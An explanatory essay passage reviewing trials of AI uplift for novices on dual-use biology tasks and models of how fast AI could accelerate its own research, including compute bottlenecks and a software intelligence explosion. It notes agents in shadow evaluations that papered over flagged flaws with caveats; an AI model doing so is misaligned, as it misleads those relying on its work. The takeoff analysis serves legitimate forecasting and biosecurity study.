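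The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or human help. The tasks were standard in molecular biology, chosen because together they resemble work that could be misused. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

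Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

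It could still rule out a very large effect. Even a 2.6-fold increase would have raised the success rate to only about 17%, well below what most experts expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the outcome. Their median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, predicting 40% with AI and 30% without.

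The results for separate tasks look somewhat better for AI. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (69%), compared with 42 of the 76 without it (55%), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Chance could explain the gap in success rates (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The same people appear at every step, so the 21 results are not independent. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical one about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

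A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory pointed in the same direction. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine three-day task. Three of the five with AI completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. The staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the figures harder to interpret. An earlier version of ChatGPT had been less useful because it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

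### Written and computer-based tests

AI makes a much bigger difference when novices only have to answer questions or work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI.

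Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that this was a rise from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong.

| Test | Number of people | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153-person trial, all three core tasks | 77 with AI, 76 without | 5.2% | 6.6% |
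| 153-person trial, growing cells | 77 with AI, 76 without | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Los Alamos pilot, first attempt | 5 with AI, 5 without | 60% | 20% |
| Written and computer-based problems | 57 in all | About 17% accuracy | About 5% accuracy |

Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups tried. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that the novices had become as capable as experts. The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them did. Some novices presumably overruled correct answers or didn't ask the right questions.

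Zhang and Hong both used models from roughly the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain why AI helped much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. The kind of work is the more likely reason, although the participants and scoring also differed.

### Whether hands-on skill is the barrier

One interpretation is that novices mostly lack practical know-how, which is hard to get from reading. In the 153-person trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos show what to do with one's hands. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is another reason to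 be cautious about self-reported savings. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review the wider evidence and conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks, while physical work remains a substantial barrier.

The other interpretation is that the novices failed largely because the models of 2025 gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the records of the 153-person trial. It concentrated on a task in which people had to plan their work on a computer before starting the hands-on part. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly at the planning stage. Twelve of them finished the task, which suggested that nearly four in five failed at the hands-on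 part.

However, the laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes behind the bad plans and handle poorly worded questions better.

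This is good evidence that hands-on skill was not the only barrier. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made good plans may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed.

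Results on written tests have already changed as models improved. Chan and colleagues describe two earlier studies, by OpenAI and RAND, in which access to AI did not significantly improve people's written answers or plans. By 2025, it clearly improved novices' answers in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Laboratory results may also improve, since some failures there begin with a wrong answer on a screen. A repeat of the 153-person trial with current models would probably find more uplift than the original did, but the published evidence doesn't show how much. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected, since their first forecasts were much too high.

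Testing novices may also miss the people who would gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. Both laboratory trials excluded people with much experience.

### How developers and governments use the evidence

AI developers used to rule out serious misuse partly by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. METR (2026), an essay by one of the researchers behind the 153-person trial, explains that this no longer works because models now beat experts on most such tests. A high score removes the easiest argument that a model is safe, though the trial showed that it doesn't prove the model is dangerous.

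Developers therefore also run trials with people. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found that its models notably improved novices' performance on misuse-related planning tasks, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. Anthropic acted without waiting for proof that novices could carry out the plans, which seems reasonable because safeguards take months to build and the harm could be very large.

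Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses both kinds of evidence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at planning experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in the institute's tests, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory task. The institute also reports from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is more worrying than Active Site's conclusion, but success with AI doesn't by itself measure uplift, because novices can also succeed without it. More than half of Active Site's internet-only group grew cells, for example. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial of 157 people that the institute commissioned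 in another field.

Trial results have so far changed estimates of risk only slightly. After learning the result of the 153-person trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. These outbreaks include accidents as well as attacks, and such small probabilities are hard to estimate, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the numbers.

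The biggest practical problem is that trials are slow. METR reports that the 153-person trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. If a trial finds a serious risk after release, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a copy, it can no longer do this, so the evidence has to come before release.

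## How far research could go without new experiments

Without new experiments, scientists could still pool old trials, recover forgotten results and link separate fields. How much progress they could make depends on how much of their work needs no experiment and how many new conclusions they could still draw from published work. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the estimates below use a range of assumed numbers to show which assumptions affect the results.

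### Time saved

Suppose a biology project takes 12 months, including three spent reading and choosing a hypothesis. If AI did that part instantly, the project would take nine months, and a team could finish four projects in the time it now needs for three, a speed-up of a third. Better reading tools couldn't improve on that, because the other nine months of work would remain. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Making the reading 100 times faster would already come close to the limit, adding only about a day to the nine months.

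The answer depends heavily on the assumption that reading and choosing take a quarter of a project, which limits the gain in pace to one-third. If they took a tenth, removing them would raise the pace by 11%, and if they took half, the pace would double. A scientist with a 45-hour week who spent the seven hours reported saved in Codreanu and colleagues' survey on more research would get about 18% more done, roughly half the one-third limit.

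These gains also depend on the laboratory being able to run more experiments. If its budget for experiments is fixed, it gains only by choosing better ones.

Better choices can also shorten a project. Suppose experiments take up six of the remaining nine months, and a model makes a third of them unnecessary, roughly the share that a predictor that is right 75% of the time could eliminate. The project then takes seven months, 1.7 times as fast as before.

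### The latent stock

The latent stock is the set of findings that synthesis could draw from today's literature but that nobody has drawn. Suppose it equals 5% of what researchers found over the past 40 years, and that they found the same amount each year. Using it up would give a one-time gain equal to two years of normal progress. If AI did this in a single year while other research continued as usual, science would seem to run at three times its usual speed, then return to its old pace. A burst of discoveries from the literature is therefore poor evidence of a lasting acceleration.

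Research output has grown over time, so the past 40 years contain less than 40 years' worth of work at today's pace. They contain about 21 years' worth if output grows 4% a year, and only five in a young field that grows 25% a year. The table shows how much normal progress the latent stock would then provide.

| Latent share of past findings | Constant output | Output growing 4% a year | Output growing 25% a year |
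|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 months | 2–3 months | Under 3 weeks |
| 5% | 2 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| 20% | 8 years | 4 years | 1 year |

New papers also add to the findings that synthesis can produce. If each year's experiments allow synthesis to add a further 5% of findings, the pace of research stays 5% higher for as long as the experiments continue.

The little evidence on the latent share comes from two unusual collections. By early 2026, AI tools had helped settle just under a tenth of the Erdős problems, mostly through literature search. When Cao and colleagues' system updated a set of Cochrane reviews, a quarter of them gained or lost a significant result. Both figures suggest a share above 5%, but they come from lists of questions already written down, which makes the answers easier to look for. Several of the medical links that AI systems proposed, however, were already in print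 or even in medical use, which suggests a lower share. An estimate anywhere from 1% to 20% seems defensible.

In laboratory biology, much of the stock would be untested links like the one between fish oil and Raynaud's. If four-fifths of the stock needs an experiment before anyone can rely on it, a freeze on experiments would leave a fifth of the two years, or about five months of progress, plus a long list of hypotheses. With a fixed number of experiments each year, the same field would make ten years of progress in a decade, or 15 if choosing experiments better raised their success rate by half. Continuing to run experiments at that fixed rate would add much more progress than faster reading could.

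### Three kinds of field

Neither estimate works for mathematics, because a freeze on experiments would change nothing there and there is no obvious way to express the unproved theorems as a share of past ones. The proofs of 2026 showed that the remaining limits are the cost of computing and the time people need to understand the results.

In medicine, experiments take years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI may well speed up drug discovery and that clinical trials would then hold back new treatments. They complain that people usually stop there instead of asking whether trials could be faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations. In the 12-month project above, halving the six months of experiments would save three months, as much as removing all the reading. Simulations would reduce the number of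 experiments but not eliminate them, because a simulation is reliable only if somebody has compared it with real results.

Machine learning falls between the two. Its experiments run on computers, so an AI agent can design, start and analyse them without waiting for cells to grow, but computing power is still scarce. How far thinking can replace experiments matters more in AI research than in any other field, because it affects how quickly AI could improve itself.

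### Research labour and experiment compute

Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own development, and forecasters disagree widely about how fast it would be. The fastest scenarios involve huge numbers of AIs doing research. These AIs would still need experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas by training and running models. Companies can copy software far faster than they can build data centres, so the number of AIs could grow faster than the compute available to them.

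Economists describe such situations with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Let *L* be research labour, human or artificial, *K* experiment compute and *Y* the pace of progress, all equal to 1 today. If the two inputs have equal weights, a standard version is

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output however much the other increases.

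At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*K*). With today's compute and ten times the labour, the pace is 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. Adding more labour shrinks 1/*L* towards zero, so the pace can never exceed 2 with today's compute.

The table gives results for other elasticities, with compute fixed. The middle column is from a scenario in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

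| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No ceiling |

The elasticity makes only a modest difference with ten times the labour, but with 900 times the labour it is the difference between a doubling and a thirtyfold increase. AI's early effects on research are therefore a poor guide to how strict the limit will be later.

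The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights, which is a convenient guess. If compute had a weight of one-third, the ceiling would be 3 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 81 for an elasticity of 0.8. With a weight of two-thirds, the ceilings would be 1.5 and 5.

With no new experiments, the formula gives zero progress at every elasticity in the table, however much labour there is. That can't be right for literature synthesis, because it uses the results of past experiments, which the formula leaves out. A fuller version would add the latent stock as a separate source that runs down with use. For machine learning, with output growing 25% a year and a latent share of 5%, that source would provide about three months of progress.

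Even this may be too high for the most advanced AI research, because companies don't publish much of it, and someone with only public papers would miss some of the most useful results. When Anthropic removed passages from an outside evaluation of its research in November 2026, it described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

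### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Forethought, a research group, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI could improve very fast even if the supply of chips stopped growing. It calls this a software intelligence explosion, where software means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Software has improved quickly before. For example, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

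In this argument, once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, better software provides more and better researchers, who improve the software again, creating a feedback loop. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Forethought compares the two effects using *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement supplies more than enough extra labour to achieve the next, so the doublings speed up; if it is below 1, they slow down. Forethought's estimates of *r* run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

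The forecast also has software progress initially speeding up by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, when AI takes over the research. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. It assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from more compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

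The initial jump may matter more than *r*. Forethought takes software efficiency to have doubled every three months before the takeover, so an eightfold jump makes the first doubling take about 11 days. Forethought's model also reduces the benefit of having many researchers work in parallel. If one sets that parameter at 0.5, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about three months with an *r* of 1.2 and six months with an *r* of 0.8. With an initial jump of only 2, they take about one year and two years. (This calculation ignores the point at which software can't become any more efficient, which Forethought's full model includes.)

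All these odds already assume that experiment compute stays constant, so the scarcity of experiments is not an objection to them. The dispute is over how well labour can replace experiments. Forethought sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, which assumes that the pace of research has no ceiling. Its median jump in pace is eightfold, which the simple formula also gives for 900 times the labour at an elasticity of 0.8. The start of Forethought's scenario is therefore compatible with a compute bottleneck, but at that elasticity the pace could double only once more, to 16 times the original, before reaching the ceiling.

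### Whether compute would stop it

Sceptics argue that AI researchers can't tell from first principles which training methods will work, so they have to try them, and that they need more trials for each success as the easy ideas run out. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made this argument more precise by borrowing an elasticity of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from 2025, reports that estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings of between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

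The essay argues that estimates from factories are a bad guide to research. The studies behind them mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by hundreds. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers considered how fast progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median guess was six times as fast. That exceeds the fivefold ceiling for an elasticity of 0.7, though it is a guess and not an experimental result.

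Another reply is that research needs compute only as a way to run experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can train twice as many on the same chips. In the formula, *K* then rises as software improves, which raises the ceiling.

Sceptics can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the largest models use all the available compute. The essay points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments had been essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is a good argument against a strict limit but a weaker one against a partial limit, because growth in the number of researchers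 over the same period may have hidden some of the effect.

The essay concludes that there is a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute within a year. Its best guess is that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, a range in which the ceiling is at least 32.

One reader objected to the formula with a thought experiment in which the only AI researcher today is Bob, who has all the existing computers but thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. Starting from Bob, the formula implies that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about fourfold. This is absurd, because existing companies are already far more than four times as fast as Bob would be. The same argument works in reverse for a company with thousands of staff and one abacus. The objection shows that a limit calculated from today's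 mix of inputs depends on how well balanced that mix is, though it doesn't prove that labour can replace compute.

*State of play of AI progress*, also from 2025, makes a less mathematical case for doubt. It describes AI research as messy work in which people look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes get lucky. In one project, a small artificial dataset unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics and reasoning, which no one could have achieved by steadily raising a score. The essay also argues that companies probably wouldn't give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute when staff are already short of it. A commenter replied that the fast scenarios are about AI that outperforms people at the whole job, including the messy parts. If so, the essay's examples give reason to expect such AI later, but they don't show that progress would be slow once it existed.

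### Why past data cannot settle it

Epoch AI also argues that existing data can't settle the dispute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes it as saying that it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other in AI research. Measuring *r* is about as hard, because counts of papers on language models miss ideas from other branches of AI, and staff numbers at one company miss ideas from universities. *r* will look too low if measured effort grows faster than true effort, and too high if it grows more slowly.

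The estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) depend heavily on such choices. Whitfill and Wu used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in two ways. In their basic model, compute and labour were substitutes. When they accounted for experiments at the largest scale becoming more expensive as the most advanced models grew, the same data suggested that the two are complements. A runaway feedback loop on fixed hardware is possible under the first result but limited under the second.

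Some more recent theory addresses a different question: when AI labour can replace human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into many tasks that all have to be done, and separates making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do tasks that only people could do before. Cheaper AI adds labour on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks left to people then limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. The paper deliberately leaves out limits on experiment compute, so it can't show whether the combined human and AI labour would have enough experiments to work with.

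Epoch AI would rather answer the question with experiments, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. This would be much better evidence than company histories, in which staff, compute and knowledge all grew together. But academics can't afford tests at the scale of the largest models, and companies that can afford them have little reason to deprive their researchers of compute.

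### METR's findings at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

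The central estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

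These figures allow a rough test of the lowest ceiling. Suppose that software used to provide half of all progress, as Forethought assumes, and that the contribution from extra compute has not changed. If overall progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone must have raised the pace of software progress about 2.6-fold, which exceeds the ceiling of 2 for an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights. At the low end of METR's range, however, the same calculation gives only a 1.5-fold increase, which is below every ceiling in the table.

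Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar view. The doubling came mostly from extra research labour while compute grew at its old rate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute already strictly limits progress. Compute could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson became much more inclined to expect that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. That difference seems justified, because the different elasticities give nearly the same prediction at a twofold speed-up.

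METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence against the sceptics, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

Other signs of acceleration also need careful interpretation. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that a large rise in the amount of code a company writes implies a much smaller rise in research progress if other work is the bottleneck. If programming takes half of a project's time, even instant programming can only double the project's speed. When code is quick to produce, staff may also try many more minor ideas without finding good ones more often.

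### AI agents on open-ended research

Most of METR's evidence from Anthropic is about tasks with clear answers. A company can make fast progress on these by trying many variations and keeping what scores best. Choosing which question to study, or noticing that a line of work has failed, is harder to score and so harder to train.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main research question of an unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The study used two papers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, further credits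 for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers did better on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

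Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money did not cause these failures. They had the resources for better tests but didn't see that they needed them. Better judgement could have helped them far more than extra compute would have.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the attempts, and they may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results for mid-2026 agents may already be out of date.

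METR's tests of public models found a similar gap in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Progress on checkable tasks continued along its exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when the models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the staff considered none of them useful. By contrast, the pilot in which METR measured a 1.8-fold speed-up between two models asked people to make a training script run faster, and they could check each change immediately by timing the script.

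Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task and expect it to slow takeoff. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations, accepts that agents can make existing AI systems much more efficient, because efficiency is easy to measure, but doubts that such gains would lead to explosive progress. If other parts of the research remain slow, even a hundredfold speed-up of the measurable parts may have little effect on the overall pace.

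The gap in open-ended work is real, but it may not last. The same objection would have applied to mathematics a few years ago, when models could do little beyond routine calculations. The gap's importance also depends on how much AI progress requires open-ended work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled suggests that a company can make some progress without it, at least on the tasks that benchmarks measure.

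### Takeoff with scarce experiments

In the simple production function, the ceiling on progress falls in proportion to compute. If AI researchers had a tenth of today's experiment compute and unlimited labour, progress could reach at most a fifth of the present pace at an elasticity of 0.5, half the present pace at 0.7, and 1.6 times the present pace at 0.8. A government that restricted experiments to slow takeoff would therefore have a large effect at an elasticity of 0.5 and a much smaller one at 0.8.

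In a complete freeze, nobody could train a model to find out whether an idea worked, so AI researchers would be left with the latent stock, mathematical theory and the records of past runs. They might produce many promising designs, but would have no way to tell the good ones from the bad. When the freeze ended, progress could be unusually fast for a while as researchers tested the backlog.

With a fixed budget, AI can get more out of each experiment by running smaller tests, stopping failing ones early and fixing bugs before they waste a run. A predictor that made a third of the runs unnecessary would have the same effect as 50% more compute, and would raise a ceiling from 2 to 3. Such gains are probably limited by how much experiment compute is wasted today, which no one seems to know.

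Training time is a further constraint. If each new generation of models takes three months to train, a company can produce at most four a year, however good its researchers are. Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten training too, but a company that uses part of an efficiency gain to train faster has less of it left for making the model more capable.

Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop never accelerates. At three times the pace, four years of progress would take 16 months.
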